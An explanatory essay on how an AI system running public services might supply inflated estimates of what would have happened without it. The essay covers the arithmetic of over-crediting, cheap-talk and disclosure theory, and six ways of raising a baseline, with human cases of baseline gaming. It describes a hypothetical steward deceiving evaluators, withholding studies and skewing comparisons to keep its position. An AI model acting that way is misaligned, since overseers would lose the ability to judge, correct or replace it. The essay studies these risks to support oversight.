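# Counterfactual estimates supplied by the AI steward being evaluated

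## What is a counterfactual estimate, and why might the AI steward be the one to supply it?

A counterfactual estimate is an estimate of what would have happened without a particular policy, treatment or institution. Evaluators need one to tell whether it did any good, because a good outcome might have happened anyway. Many patients recover without medicine, and crime sometimes falls under governments that did nothing about it. The organisation that runs a programme usually has a stake in the answer, and often makes the estimate too.

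People would face the same difficulty with an *AI steward*, an AI system that runs part of society on their behalf, such as a health service or a power grid. The case for keeping the steward would rest on comparing life under it with life without it. The steward might well have the data, simulations and expertise needed for that comparison, and people would use the result to help decide whether to keep it in charge.

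No AI steward exists today, but some governments have announced plans that move toward one. In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates set a goal of moving half of its government sectors and services within two years to agentic AI, systems that carry out chains of actions on their own. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the prime minister expects AI to manage operations and "even evaluate results". AI would then both do the work and evaluate it. In late November 2026 the plan still consisted largely of targets to train 80,000 federal employees in AI and cut the time government operations take by at least half, as Gokulan reported in *UAE's next AI leap*. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, a chief information officer at a finance company, said the 50% goal is achievable if it counts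 services in which AI only assists, but that fully autonomous decisions in complex areas still face problems of trust and accountability.

Albania's "AI minister" is further from being a steward than its title suggests. Prime Minister Edi Rama presented the system, Diella, in September 2025 as the minister in charge of public procurement, but Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2025) points out that the constitution allows only humans to be ministers. Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created* reports that Rama has since announced a second procurement system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with doubts can check the process by hand.

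Evidence about stewards therefore has to come from human institutions that estimated their own impact, from today's AI systems when they estimate how people would have fared without them, and from economic theory about experts with a stake in their own advice.

### The health steward

Suppose an AI steward runs the health service of a province where 400 people in every 100,000 die each year. That death rate is the *observed outcome*, which anyone with access to the death register can calculate. The *counterfactual*, which nobody ever observes, is the death rate the province would have had if the steward had not been in charge. A *baseline* is someone's estimate of the counterfactual. The steward's baseline is 600 deaths per 100,000, while an *independent estimator*, here a body that gains nothing from the result, arrives at 480.

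The *credited benefit* is the difference between the baseline and the observed outcome. It is 200 deaths averted per 100,000 people a year using the steward's baseline, and 80 using the outside baseline.

The meaning of "counterfactual" varies. The World Bank's *Research design for impact evaluation* uses it for the statistical description that evaluators construct. It helps to have separate words for that description and what it describes, because everything in dispute here concerns the difference between them. It also helps to specify which alternative the baseline describes. "Without the steward" could mean the old health service run by people, the same service with ordinary software, or no organised service at all, and each has its own death rate. In the example, it means the service that people would otherwise have run.

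### Why small errors in the baseline become large errors of credit

The steward's baseline is 25% higher than the outside one (600 against 480), yet its credited benefit is two and a half times as large. The reason is that the benefit is a small difference between two large numbers. Write $O$ for the observed death rate and $C$ for the counterfactual, and let the baseline exceed $C$ by a fraction $e$. Then the credited benefit is

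$$C(1+e) - O = (C - O) + eC.$$

The true benefit is $C - O$, and the whole error $eC$ lands on top of it. Dividing by the true benefit gives

$$1 + e \cdot \frac{C}{C - O}.$$

If the outside estimate is right, $C/(C-O)$ is 480/80, or 6. Each 1% overstatement of the baseline therefore overstates the benefit by 6%, so a 25% overstatement of the baseline overstates the benefit by 150%.

The multiplier depends on how much good the steward really does. Here is the same province with the same 400 deaths, for five different truths about what would have happened otherwise, each with a baseline that is only 10% too high:

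| Deaths per 100,000 without the steward | True benefit | Credited benefit | Credited ÷ true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 800 | 920 | 1.15 |
| 480 | 80 | 128 | 1.6 |
| 410 | 10 | 51 | 5.1 |
| 400 | 0 | 40 | undefined |
| 380 | −20 | 18 | wrong sign |

A generous baseline makes much more difference to the evaluation of a mediocre steward than to that of an excellent one. In the bottom row, a steward that causes 20 extra deaths per 100,000 people appears to prevent 18. So a modest error hides the reason to replace the steward in the cases where people would most want to do so.

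*Baseline inflation* means using a baseline that makes the world without the steward look worse than the evidence supports. The *over-crediting ratio* measures its effect by dividing the claimed benefit by the benefit that an independent estimate finds, here 200/80, or 2.5. Both benefits are estimates, so the ratio is uncertain. If the outside figure of 480 could be off by 5% either way, the counterfactual lies between 456 and 504, the benefit between 56 and 104, and the ratio between about 3.6 and 1.9. A baseline that is too low can also hurt the steward, and one of 400, a sixth below the outside figure, would reduce its credited benefit to zero.

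Whether the gap between 200 and 80 matters depends on the alternatives. A province choosing between this steward and the old service would keep the steward on either estimate. But if a reformed human service could have averted 100 deaths per 100,000 at the same cost, the province would keep the steward under the baseline that gives 200 and choose the reformed service under the one that gives 80.

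### What it takes to estimate something nobody can observe

The *Handbook on Impact Evaluation*, a World Bank manual, describes evaluation as essentially a problem of missing data, because nobody can observe how a programme's participants would have fared without it. Measuring what did happen more accurately doesn't solve this. A more careful count of the province's deaths would make the 400 more reliable, but it wouldn't help to choose between 480 and 600. According to the *Handbook*, the next best option is a *comparison group*, which here means people, places or periods without the steward.

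Here is one way the two baselines could arise. Suppose the province recorded 600 deaths per 100,000 in the last year before the steward took over. Using that year as the comparison gives a baseline of 600. But suppose death rates in the neighbouring provinces, none of which has a steward, fell by a fifth over the same period because fewer people smoked and a new heart drug came into use. Applying that fall to the province gives a baseline of 480. Both calculations start from accurate records, but they rest on different assumptions about what would have kept changing without the steward.

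An estimate therefore takes more than records. The estimator needs the old death register, and preferably ages, causes of death and hospital admissions too, for the neighbours as well as the province. It needs a comparison group that resembles the province closely enough to be useful. It also needs a model, a set of assumptions written as calculations, to turn the comparison into a number, because the neighbours may be younger or richer, and the drug may have reached them earlier. Finally, somebody has to judge the model, for example by asking whether the neighbours' death rates were moving in step with the province's before the steward arrived, and whether the old service would have bought the drug at all. A reader without that skill has little basis for choosing between two baselines except who produced each one.

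### How the means of estimation could pass to the steward

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through a series of small handovers, without any deliberate bid for power by AI systems. They reason that institutions depend on human labour and thought, which gives people some control over institutions beyond the formal controls of voting and consumer choice. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of control weaken. Kulveit and colleagues also expect societies to invest less in human skills. A state run by AI might look "highly efficient and even benevolent", they write, while any review of its decisions "may depend on yet more AI-driven cognition".

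The handover in the province could happen gradually. The steward keeps the health records because it runs the clinics. It builds a simulation of the population to plan hospital beds, and the simulation soon becomes the cheapest way to answer any question about the population, including what would have happened under different management. The health ministry stops replacing the epidemiologists who retire, since it no longer needs them for daily work. If the neighbouring provinces then adopt stewards of their own, the province also loses its comparison group. Each step saves money, and the steward ends up evaluating itself without anyone having decided that it should.

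The argument for gradual disempowerment is disputed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including the one by Kulveit and colleagues, for what they leave out. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examines disempowerment in people's present use of language models, expects people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI. That would leave a period, possibly a long one, in which human analysts still helped produce the baseline. But the worry about baselines would arise even without the rest of gradual disempowerment if the records, the model and the skill ended up in one place, and a single large contract might be enough for that.

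*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes handing over work from losing control, which happens when people can no longer change the objectives, the rules or who holds authority. A province that can dismiss its steward has kept control, at least formally. To decide whether it should dismiss the steward, it needs a baseline against which to judge the steward's performance.

### A conflict of interest without an accusation

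Medicine has a well-developed account of this kind of position. The National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will weigh too heavily in a judgment that ought to serve a primary one. For doctors and researchers, the primary interests include the welfare of patients and the integrity of research. The secondary interests include money, promotion and recognition, which are legitimate within limits. For the health steward, the primary interest is a true account of whether the province is healthier, and the secondary interest is that the steward stays in charge. That secondary interest can exist even if the system wants nothing, either because a company earns fees while the steward runs or because the steward's training rewarded results that made it look successful.

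On this definition, the conflict exists whether or not it distorts any number. In the National Academies wording, it is "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". According to the chapter, policies do not rely on investigating motives because outsiders can seldom establish them, since professional work consists of many small judgments, a lot of them close calls. Many of the people affected also lack the knowledge to judge the decision itself, and the experts who have it may reach their verdict only after the damage is done.

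This account concerns human professionals, and some parts of it apply to an AI system better than others. The definition applies unchanged, because it doesn't depend on anyone's inner life. The point about close calls also applies, because a baseline is built from them. The research showing that even small gifts can sway doctors, sometimes without their noticing, is weak evidence about an AI system, whose leanings depend on how its developers trained it. Developers can also run the same system thousands of times under altered conditions, which nobody can do with a doctor, so its dispositions might be easier to establish than a person's motives.

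### Intent, trained bias and unexamined error

Suppose the true counterfactual is 480 and the steward reports 600. There are several ways this could have come about.

The report may be a deception. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can intend anything, but as a working definition, the system deceives if its own calculations favour 480 and it reports 600 because of the effect that number will have on readers. The intent may also be human, since a company that sells the steward could instruct it to use whichever baseline makes the steward look best.

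Training could also lead the steward to report 600 without a hidden estimate of 480. Developers shape an AI system by scoring its outputs and adjusting it towards those that score well. If the people or programs doing the scoring preferred reports of success, even slightly, the steward could learn to treat last year's death rate as a natural comparison and the neighbours' falling rates as a poor one. Asked for its best estimate, it would then sincerely answer 600, to the extent that an AI system can be sincere.

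The remaining possibility is an ordinary mistake that goes uncorrected because its result is welcome. Suppose an unbiased steward estimates the 480 as 540 half the time and 420 the other half. When the estimate is 420, the credited benefit shrinks to 20, so the engineers suspect a fault, find it and correct the baseline to 480. When the estimate is 540, the steward seems to be doing well and nobody checks. The published baselines are then 540 half the time and 480 the other half, so they average 510, and the average credited benefit is 110 instead of 80. Nobody has lied, but the credited benefit is inflated because the engineers checked only the low estimates.

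The province may not be able to tell these cases apart, because in each one it receives a number and a plausible method. But they need different remedies. Penalties for lying might deter a deceptive steward or its owner, but they wouldn't correct a bias left by training. Developers would have to find that bias by testing the system on cases where the answer is known. To catch a welcome mistake, the province needs someone who checks a flattering baseline as carefully as an embarrassing one.

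## Can a steward's own estimate be evidence that it deserves trust?

The health steward's claim to prevent 200 deaths per 100,000 each year can't justify trusting it to estimate honestly and well, though the case for trusting it would probably start there. The claim depends on the steward's own baseline of 600, and anyone who accepts that baseline already trusts the steward's estimates in this way.

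Thomas Reid described a version of this problem in the eighteenth century. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts, he compared using reason to prove that reason is reliable with asking a man whether he is honest. The answer is useless because an honest man and a liar would both say yes. William Alston later called this fault *epistemic circularity*. A long record doesn't fix it if the source also decides what counts as a success. Ten annual reports of 200 deaths averted don't establish ten successes, because each figure depends on the steward's own baseline.

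Philosophers disagree about whether such arguments are always bad. Alston and Michael Bergmann have defended some of them, while Patrick Bondy argues that both defences face important difficulties. The defences are most tempting for sources that people can't do without, since nobody can check reason without reasoning. A province has less excuse for arguing in a circle, because it can compare the steward's baseline with someone else's, as long as someone else can produce one. It also has the death register, and if deaths rose from 600 to 900 after the steward took over, people would have grounds for worry whatever baseline the steward gave. The circularity concerns how much credit the steward deserves for the deaths that didn't happen.

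### How far a favourable report should change anyone's mind

A report can still be evidence if trustworthy stewards are more likely to make it than untrustworthy ones. Call a steward *benevolent* if it serves the province and reports its best estimate, and *self-serving* if its reports lean towards whatever keeps it in charge, whether through deceit, training or its owner's instructions. Suppose the province thinks each equally likely. A benevolent steward reports a large benefit with probability 0.95, because it usually achieves one. A self-serving steward does so with probability 0.90, because it claims a large benefit unless the claim would be too easy to refute. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the steward is benevolent, given a report of a large benefit, is

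$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.50}{0.95 \times 0.50 + 0.90 \times 0.50} = \frac{0.475}{0.925} \approx 0.51.$$

The report has raised the province's confidence from 0.50 to 0.51. The size of the claimed benefit doesn't itself affect this increase, and a report of 300 deaths averted would raise confidence no further if both kinds of steward were about equally likely to make it.

Twenty such reports would raise the probability to about 0.75 if each were an independent test. They probably wouldn't be, because a steward that used a flattering model last year is likely to use it again, and the province learns almost nothing from a second run.

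The strength of a steward's report as evidence that it deserves trust depends on how often a self-serving steward would make the same report. Throughout the table, a benevolent steward makes the report with probability 0.95, and the starting probability that the steward is benevolent is 0.50.

| Chance that a self-serving steward makes the report | Probability that the steward is benevolent, after the report |
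|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |

To get into the lower rows, the steward has to make a claim that a self-serving steward couldn't make, or could make only by risking a loss. For instance, it might justify its high baseline by claiming that the new heart drug reached the neighbouring provinces years before the old service would have bought it. The neighbours' pharmacies have the receipts, so a false claim would soon be disproved. Or the company that owns the steward might agree to forfeit its fee if an independent estimator later finds fewer than 150 deaths averted. A company whose steward averts 200 deaths would seldom lose the fee, but one whose steward averts 80 usually would, so it would be reluctant to sign. Payments for accurate forecasts work on a similar principle. None of this helps if the steward also supplies the receipts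 or chooses the estimator.

### What an interested expert can convey by talk alone

Economists have worked out how much people can learn from an expert with a stake in the answer. Their models describe human advisers, salesmen and managers, and assume that these experts tailor their reports to how they expect readers to react.

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed a better-informed sender whose message affects a receiver's decision, which in turn affects the welfare of both. Later economists call such messages *cheap talk* when sending them does not itself reduce the sender's payoff. Crawford and Sobel found that in equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing its behaviour, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information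 Transmission"*, corrected errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem stands.

The province's numbers illustrate why exact figures fail. Suppose the true benefit is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 200 deaths averted per 100,000. The province wants to give the steward a budget that matches the benefit, and the steward wants the budget that would suit a benefit 20 higher. Each one's loss grows with the square of the budget's distance from the one it prefers. If the province accepted the steward's exact figures, the steward would add 20 to each. If the province then subtracted 20, the steward would add 40 instead. Whatever rule the province used to infer the true benefit from exact figures, the steward would have a reason to misreport.

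A vaguer report can still be credible. Suppose the steward can say only "below 60" or "above 60", and the province sets the budget for a benefit of 30 or 130, the middle of each range. If the true benefit is 40, the steward wants the province to act as if the benefit were 60. That is closer to 30 than to 130, so the steward truthfully reports the lower range. If the true benefit is 100, it wants the province to act on 120, so it truthfully reports the higher range. If the true benefit is exactly 60, it wants 80, which is equally far from 30 and 130.

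If the steward wanted only 5 more than the truth, its reports could distinguish four ranges, with boundaries at 20, 60 and 120. The top range would be four times as wide as the bottom one, so the most flattering reports would be the least precise. If the steward wanted at least 50 more than the truth, its reports would convey nothing. The same is true of a steward that wants to stay in charge however little good it does, because it would always send whichever message made its dismissal least likely.

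People follow the theory closely enough for it to be useful, though not exactly. *Biased recommendations from biased and unbiased experts* reports an experiment in which decision makers partly discounted recommendations for the action that a biased expert favoured. The recommendations could still persuade them, making them less likely to reject both of the actions on offer.

### Evidence the steward can show or withhold

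*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a line of research in which experts can withhold information but can't lie about it. Milgrom (1981) helped start this research with *Good News and Bad News*, which models a salesman whose commission rises with the amount a buyer purchases. The salesman may conceal facts about the product but can't misreport them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him or because the law forbids it. Milgrom proved that if the buyer draws sensible conclusions from each report, including a vague one, the salesman discloses everything that matters to the purchase.

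Suppose the steward holds one verifiable study of its own benefit, and the result is equally likely to be 0, 50, 100, 150 or 200. If the province assumed that an unpublished result was 100, the average, a steward with 150 or 200 would publish. Silence would then mean 0, 50 or 100, which average 50, so a steward with 100 would publish too. That would leave 0 and 50, which average 25, so a steward with 50 would also publish. Only a steward with 0 has nothing to gain by publishing, so the province can read silence as 0 and thereby force disclosure, even without any power to inspect.

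The argument depends on the province knowing that a study exists. As Milgrom points out, the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." If we change the example so that half the time no usable study exists, and the average benefit in those cases is 100, a steward with a result of 0 or 50 can stay silent and pass for one without a study. The province should then estimate a silent steward's benefit at about 79, so a steward that knows its benefit is zero gets credit for 79.

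Economists have found the same pattern in markets. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* explains that sellers with sufficiently bad news can hide among sellers who have no news at all. In *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a product test is occasionally inconclusive, and a seller who knows the product is poor stays silent so that buyers will think the test was inconclusive. Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, reach a similar result for company managers, but show that some of them can be caught. When investors learn bad news from another source, managers may suddenly produce information to show that things aren't as bad as feared, which reveals that they had it all along. A province could watch for the same thing. If an outside audit put the benefit at 20 and the steward promptly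 produced an old study that put it at 50, the province would know the steward had been holding the study back.

An AI steward would be closer to the cases where disclosure fails than to those where it succeeds. It could run thousands of simulations overnight, and the province wouldn't know how many it had run or what they showed. A log of every analysis, kept outside the steward's control, would restore some of the sceptic's power, but reading it would take a lot of work. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a fixed number of facts, and shows that the salesman may then report exactly that many, choosing the most favourable. A buyer who knows how many facts there are can allow for this by assuming that every unreported fact is no better than the worst reported one.

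Even a complete log wouldn't contain the counterfactual. Auditors could verify that a calculation yields 600, but not that 600 people in every 100,000 would have died under the old service.

### Interpreting records that everyone can see

An expert can mislead an audience without hiding or altering any data, by supplying a model for interpreting it. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021) study this kind of persuasion in *Using Models to Persuade*. In their analysis, the audience prefers whichever available model makes the data most probable, given its prior beliefs.

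Their example is an entrepreneur whose first two start-ups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor with no other information starts out regarding every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that one constant rate in fact governs all the start-ups, in which case the investor should expect the sixth to succeed with probability 57%. The entrepreneur proposes instead that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three count, which raises the prediction to 80%. The observed sequence has a probability of 8.3% under the entrepreneur's model and 1.7% under the true one, so an investor who picks the model that fits better will pick the false one.

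A steward could do the same with a public death register. If death rates fell for a decade and then rose in the two years before the steward arrived, the rise might reflect two bad winters during a continuing decline. It might also be the start of a lasting increase, which would make the baseline much higher. The second account can easily fit the records better because it adds a turning point exactly where the data turn.

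Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that this kind of persuasion has limits, because a model that makes the data unsurprising also gives people little reason to change their minds. Nobody can use one successful free throw to prove that a player is the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. Similarly, a steward with unremarkable records would struggle to convince people that 5,000 in every 100,000 would have died without it. But publishing more data doesn't reliably protect people from a misleading model. A longer history gives the steward more places to claim that something changed, and when the data are noisy, the true model may fit so badly that people prefer the steward's, even if a watchdog presents the true one. Persuaders also do better when they can give each listener a different model in private, as a steward could if it briefed the finance and health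 ministers separately.

These results assume that the audience can't invent its own models, doesn't discount models supplied by a biased expert, and doesn't consider that the expert chose the model after seeing the data. Schwartzstein and Sunderam report that their main results broadly hold when the audience is more sceptical. A health ministry that had let its epidemiologists go would largely meet the first condition. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) argues that computing resources, natural or artificial, are a key part of the effort needed to produce a persuasive message. A steward with abundant computing power could therefore search many more interpretations than the ministry.

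*Causal Persuasion* (2026) models two audiences: a naive one that accepts any causal story consistent with the data it sees, and a sophisticated one that accepts a story only if the data rule out the alternatives. It draws on experiments in which people struggled to form or express their own models but were very good at rejecting models that contradicted the data. The stricter rule would protect the province from most stories about why deaths fell, but it would also lead the province to reject many true ones, since ordinary health records seldom rule out every alternative.

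### What the province loses by discounting the steward

An honest steward with the best records and the best model would also have the best estimate, and a province that ignored it would lose useful information, which could lead to many more deaths. For example, a steward might avert 200 deaths per 100,000 people a year if it is benevolent and 80 if it is self-serving, while a reformed human service would avert 100. Replacing the steward would then result in 100 more deaths per 100,000 a year if it is benevolent and 20 fewer if it is self-serving. On those figures alone, the province should keep the steward unless the probability that it is benevolent is below one in six.

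The steward's report does little to justify that decision, though, because it raised the probability only from 0.50 to 0.51. Almost all the support comes from the starting figure of 0.50, and the province needs some other reason to believe that figure, such as tests before deployment or estimates that outsiders have checked. The province can use the steward's estimate as an input without treating it as evidence that the steward deserves trust.

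How to discount the steward's estimate depends on where the bias comes from. An adaptive steward would respond to a known discount by exaggerating more, as in the budget example. If training had instead left the steward with a steady 25% overstatement, dividing its baseline by 1.25 would correct it. That correction would gradually stop working if the developers kept adjusting the system towards versions that won contract renewals, because they would then be selecting for baselines high enough to offset the discount.

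### Admissions and understatement

Reports that harm the steward's position deserve more weight than reports that help it. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) models an adviser who receives a signal about which of two states is true. The adviser may be good, with the same aims as the decision maker, or bad, always pushing for one particular decision. Suppose a steward reports whether its benefit is large or small, and both are equally likely at the start. The steward is equally likely to be good or biased, and its signal is right 90% of the time. With no future reputation to protect, a good steward reports its signal and a biased one always reports "large". A report of "large" then raises the probability of a large benefit from 50% to 63%, while a report of "small" lowers it to 10%.

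A steward's admission that its benefit was small can be believable and still count against it. In the earlier example, a benevolent steward failed to report a large benefit 5% of the time and a self-serving one 10% of the time. A report of a small benefit would lower the probability of benevolence from one half to one third, because benevolent stewards more often have a large benefit to report.

A self-serving steward might also admit small failures on purpose. Morris cites earlier work showing that a bad adviser will sometimes tell the truth to build a reputation and then exploit it. Admitting that it planned a vaccination round badly does the steward little harm if it makes people more willing to believe the figure of 600. Self-interest would less easily explain an admission that the old service would have done just as well, since that would remove the reason for keeping the steward.

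A benevolent steward might instead understate its effect. In Morris's model, an adviser who expects to be consulted again always damages its reputation by announcing the result a biased adviser would favour, even if that result later proves correct. A good adviser who wants people to listen in future therefore has a reason to misreport now. If reputation matters enough to the good adviser, its advice conveys no information. A steward that had averted 200 deaths per 100,000 might report 100 so that the province would heed its warning about the next epidemic.

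In Morris's model, concern for reputation also restrains bad advisers and helps expose them, and these gains can be larger or smaller than the losses. But the possibility of understatement gives the province no reason to round a steward's estimate up. If benevolent stewards became modest and reported a large benefit only 60% of the time, while self-serving ones still did so 90% of the time, a report of a large benefit would lower the probability of benevolence from 0.50 to 0.40.

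## How can a steward make the world without it look worse?

A steward can raise its baseline in at least six ways without publishing a false number. Each affects a different part of the estimate. The table gives an invented example of each for the health steward, and the rest of the section explains them. Since the observed death rate stays at 400, every death added to the outside baseline of 480 also adds one to the credited benefit of 80.

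| Channel | Deaths per 100,000 added to the baseline | Trace it leaves | Who could see the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records and definitions | 30 | A jump in the figures when the counting rules changed | Statisticians with the old rules and a sample of old records |
| Choice of comparison group | 60 | Provinces or years missing from the comparison | Anyone with the neighbours' death registers |
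| Assuming nobody would have adapted | 60 | Fixed behaviour in the simulation | Modellers who can read and rerun it |
| Choice of outcome and time horizon | 233 by year 20 | Outcomes that vanish between reports, or a forecast with no source | Readers who kept the earlier reports |
| Credit for existing trends | 120 | The same improvement in places without a steward | Anyone with the neighbours' death registers |
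| Acting on the comparison group | 30 | Odd behaviour while someone measures the baseline | Staff, neighbours and passers-by |

### Records and definitions

Suppose the old service's death register included visitors who died in the province's hospitals, about 30 for every 100,000 residents, while the steward's register includes only residents. Both registers are accurate under their own rules. But an estimator who builds the baseline from the old register without removing the visitors gets 510 instead of 480, and the benefit credited to the steward rises from 80 to 110.

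Death counts are harder to skew than most outcomes, because people rarely disagree about who has died, but counts of "avoidable deaths" are much easier to skew. A steward could search the old service's case notes with better diagnostic software and find many avoidable deaths that the doctors missed. Unless it examined its own cases just as closely, the old service would look worse partly because its records had been searched more thoroughly. While the old notes survive, an outside statistician could check for this by mixing old and new cases, removing the dates and applying one definition to all of them.

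### The choice of comparison group

The steward's baseline of 600 is the death rate in the old service's last year, and the outside estimate of 480 lowers it by a fifth, the fall seen in neighbouring provinces. But an estimator still has to choose which neighbours to use. Suppose there are eight, and their death rates fell by between 10% and 30%. A steward that compares itself only with those where the rate fell by 10% gets a baseline of 540 and a credited benefit of 140. It might have a defensible reason, since those provinces could be the closest to its own in age and income. Sellers of forest-carbon credits have had similar freedom in choosing reference areas. The choice of statistical model gives an estimator further freedom.

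The starting year matters too. A province is more likely to bring in a steward after a bad year than after a good one, and bad years tend to be followed by better ones whoever is in charge. If 600 was unusually high and 570 was typical, a fall of a fifth from 570 gives a baseline of 456 and a credited benefit of only 56. The independent estimator could also make the mistake of starting from 600, even with no stake in the result.

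### Assuming that nobody would have adapted

A simulation of life without the steward has to assume something about what people would have done instead, and the easiest assumption is that they would have carried on as before. Suppose an epidemic reaches the province and would kill 120 people in every 100,000 if nobody changed their behaviour. Without the steward, frightened residents and the old health ministry would have prevented half of those deaths. A simulation that leaves out their response overstates the baseline by 60 deaths per 100,000.

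The Covid-19 pandemic produced a well-known dispute over this assumption, though it involved academic researchers evaluating government policies rather than an institution evaluating itself. In *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*, Flaxman and colleagues (2020) studied 11 countries up to 4 May 2020. They used recorded deaths to estimate infections and changes in the reproduction number, the average number of people each infected person infects. Their model let this number fall only when a government introduced a measure such as a school closure or a lockdown. To represent a world without the measures, they kept it at its starting value. They estimated that the measures had averted about 3.1 million deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million). The 11 countries had recorded about 130,000 deaths.

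People also stay at home because they are afraid, and the model counted any such caution as an effect of whichever measure arrived at about the same time. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) used phone-location data to compare US businesses under different local rules. Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. Shopping is a rough guide to infection, and Americans may have reacted differently from Europeans, but the result makes it hard to believe that behaviour would have stayed the same without the measures.

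Flaxman and colleagues had acknowledged this in their paper. They expected transmission to have fallen somewhat without government action, which would make their estimate of deaths without the measures too high. They also noted that their model left out the extra deaths that would have followed if patients had overwhelmed the hospitals, which would make the estimate too low. Soltesz and colleagues (2020) then reran the original code for a comment in *Nature*, *The effect of interventions on COVID-19*. They accepted that the measures had reduced the spread of the virus, but argued that the model couldn't reliably separate the effect of one measure from another. In a published reply, Flaxman and colleagues stood by their conclusion that lockdowns had a large effect.

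Leaving out voluntary caution affects how large the estimated benefit is more than whether there was one. If such caution would have prevented half of the roughly 3.2 million deaths in the model's counterfactual, the measures would still have averted about 1.5 million. But if a steward's true benefit were small, the same omission could account for most of its estimated benefit. Critics could also test this model because they had its code, whereas a steward that kept its simulation private could make the same assumption undetected.

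### The choice of outcome and time horizon

A steward can report only the outcomes on which it does best. Suppose that, compared with the outside baseline, deaths from heart disease are down by 100 per 100,000 and deaths from other causes are up by 20. If the steward reported only on heart disease, it could accurately claim to have averted 100 deaths per 100,000, although the overall benefit is 80. Readers would notice the omission if last year's report had covered all causes, but would have more trouble if the steward had always reported only on heart disease, perhaps because it expected to do well there. The province could prevent this by choosing the outcomes before the steward starts work.

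A longer time horizon gives small assumptions room to grow. Suppose the steward assumes that the old service would have deteriorated, with death rates rising by 2% a year, while an outside estimator sees no reason to expect any change from 480. After 20 years the steward's baseline is

$$480 \times 1.02^{20} \approx 713,$$

and its credited benefit is 313 if the observed rate is still 400. The assumption looks modest in any one year, and no evidence available at the start could refute it. A short horizon can flatter the steward as well. If it saved money by training fewer nurses, the early reports would include the savings and miss the later shortage.

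### Credit for trends already under way

The gap of 120 between the steward's baseline and the outside one is an example, since the neighbours' death rates fell without a steward.

A recent case in the US electricity industry partly concerned the same issue. Some US grid operators run capacity markets, in which they pay in advance for power at peak demand or for measures that will reduce that demand. In April 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates these markets, ordered the energy-efficiency company American Efficient to pay $722 million in penalties and give up $410 million in profits. See (2026) said in *Commissioner See's Table Comments Regarding Commission's April 15, 2026 Order* that the company paid a few cents for sales data on products such as efficient light bulbs and did nothing more to reduce demand. According to Utility Dive, FERC found that the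 company had sold efficiency resources that it didn't control or that wouldn't reduce consumption below what it would have been anyway. Akin Gump's *FERC Issues Landmark Enforcement Order in American Efficient* reports that another commissioner, LaCerte, objected to the sale of "modeled, hypothetical savings as real capacity". Camacho (2026) reported in *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine* that the company denies wrongdoing.

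FERC also accused American Efficient of making misleading statements, but an institution can take credit for a trend without making any. Even an accurate record of people buying efficient bulbs doesn't show that they bought them because of the company.

### Acting on the world to move the baseline

An institution can also change the behaviour from which someone else calculates its baseline. In electricity *demand-response* programmes, grid operators pay customers to use less power than they otherwise would when demand is high. The operators estimate what a customer would otherwise have used from its consumption at other times, which the customer can change.

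Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine with its own generators, joined a programme run by the grid operator ISO New England in July 2007. FERC's *Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013) describes what it did. The operator set a new customer's baseline by averaging its hourly use of grid power between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. over five working days. Shortly before 7 a.m. on each of those days, Lincoln turned one generator down by about 3 megawatts and bought the missing power from the grid, then turned the generator back up in the evening. This raised its use of grid power during the measured hours from about 16 megawatts to 19. Afterwards the mill went back to running normally, and the operator's formula counted its normal use as a reduction every day.

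New meter readings should soon have brought the baseline down again, but the operator's formula skipped any day on which the operator had accepted the customer's offer to cut consumption. After confirming this with Constellation, the company that had enrolled it, Lincoln offered a cut on almost every working day at the minimum price, and the operator nearly always accepted. After six months the baseline had fallen only from 19.39 megawatts to 17.73. Lincoln had spent about $10,000 on extra power to inflate the baseline and received $379,016 in return.

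Rumford Paper, another Maine mill, used the same method on a larger scale. It normally generated almost all its own electricity. According to FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), a consultant proposed the plan, and the mill turned its generator down by 30 to 40 megawatts while the operator measured the baseline. The extra power cost $120,000, which Rumford expected to recover within a week. Its senior managers repeatedly asked whether the plan was legitimate, and the consultant assured them it was. Electricity customers in New England paid $3.3 million for reductions that never happened, and Rumford received $2.8 million of that money.

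ISO New England's market monitors referred the matter to FERC, which opened an investigation in March 2008. Lincoln's meter readings were already a strong clue, because its consumption rose just before measurement began and fell just after it ended. Lincoln argued in its defence that the operator and Constellation had had those readings all along and had never objected. Constellation wrote to its customers in January 2008 that some of them might have inflated their baselines, but by then Lincoln had been collecting payments for more than five months.

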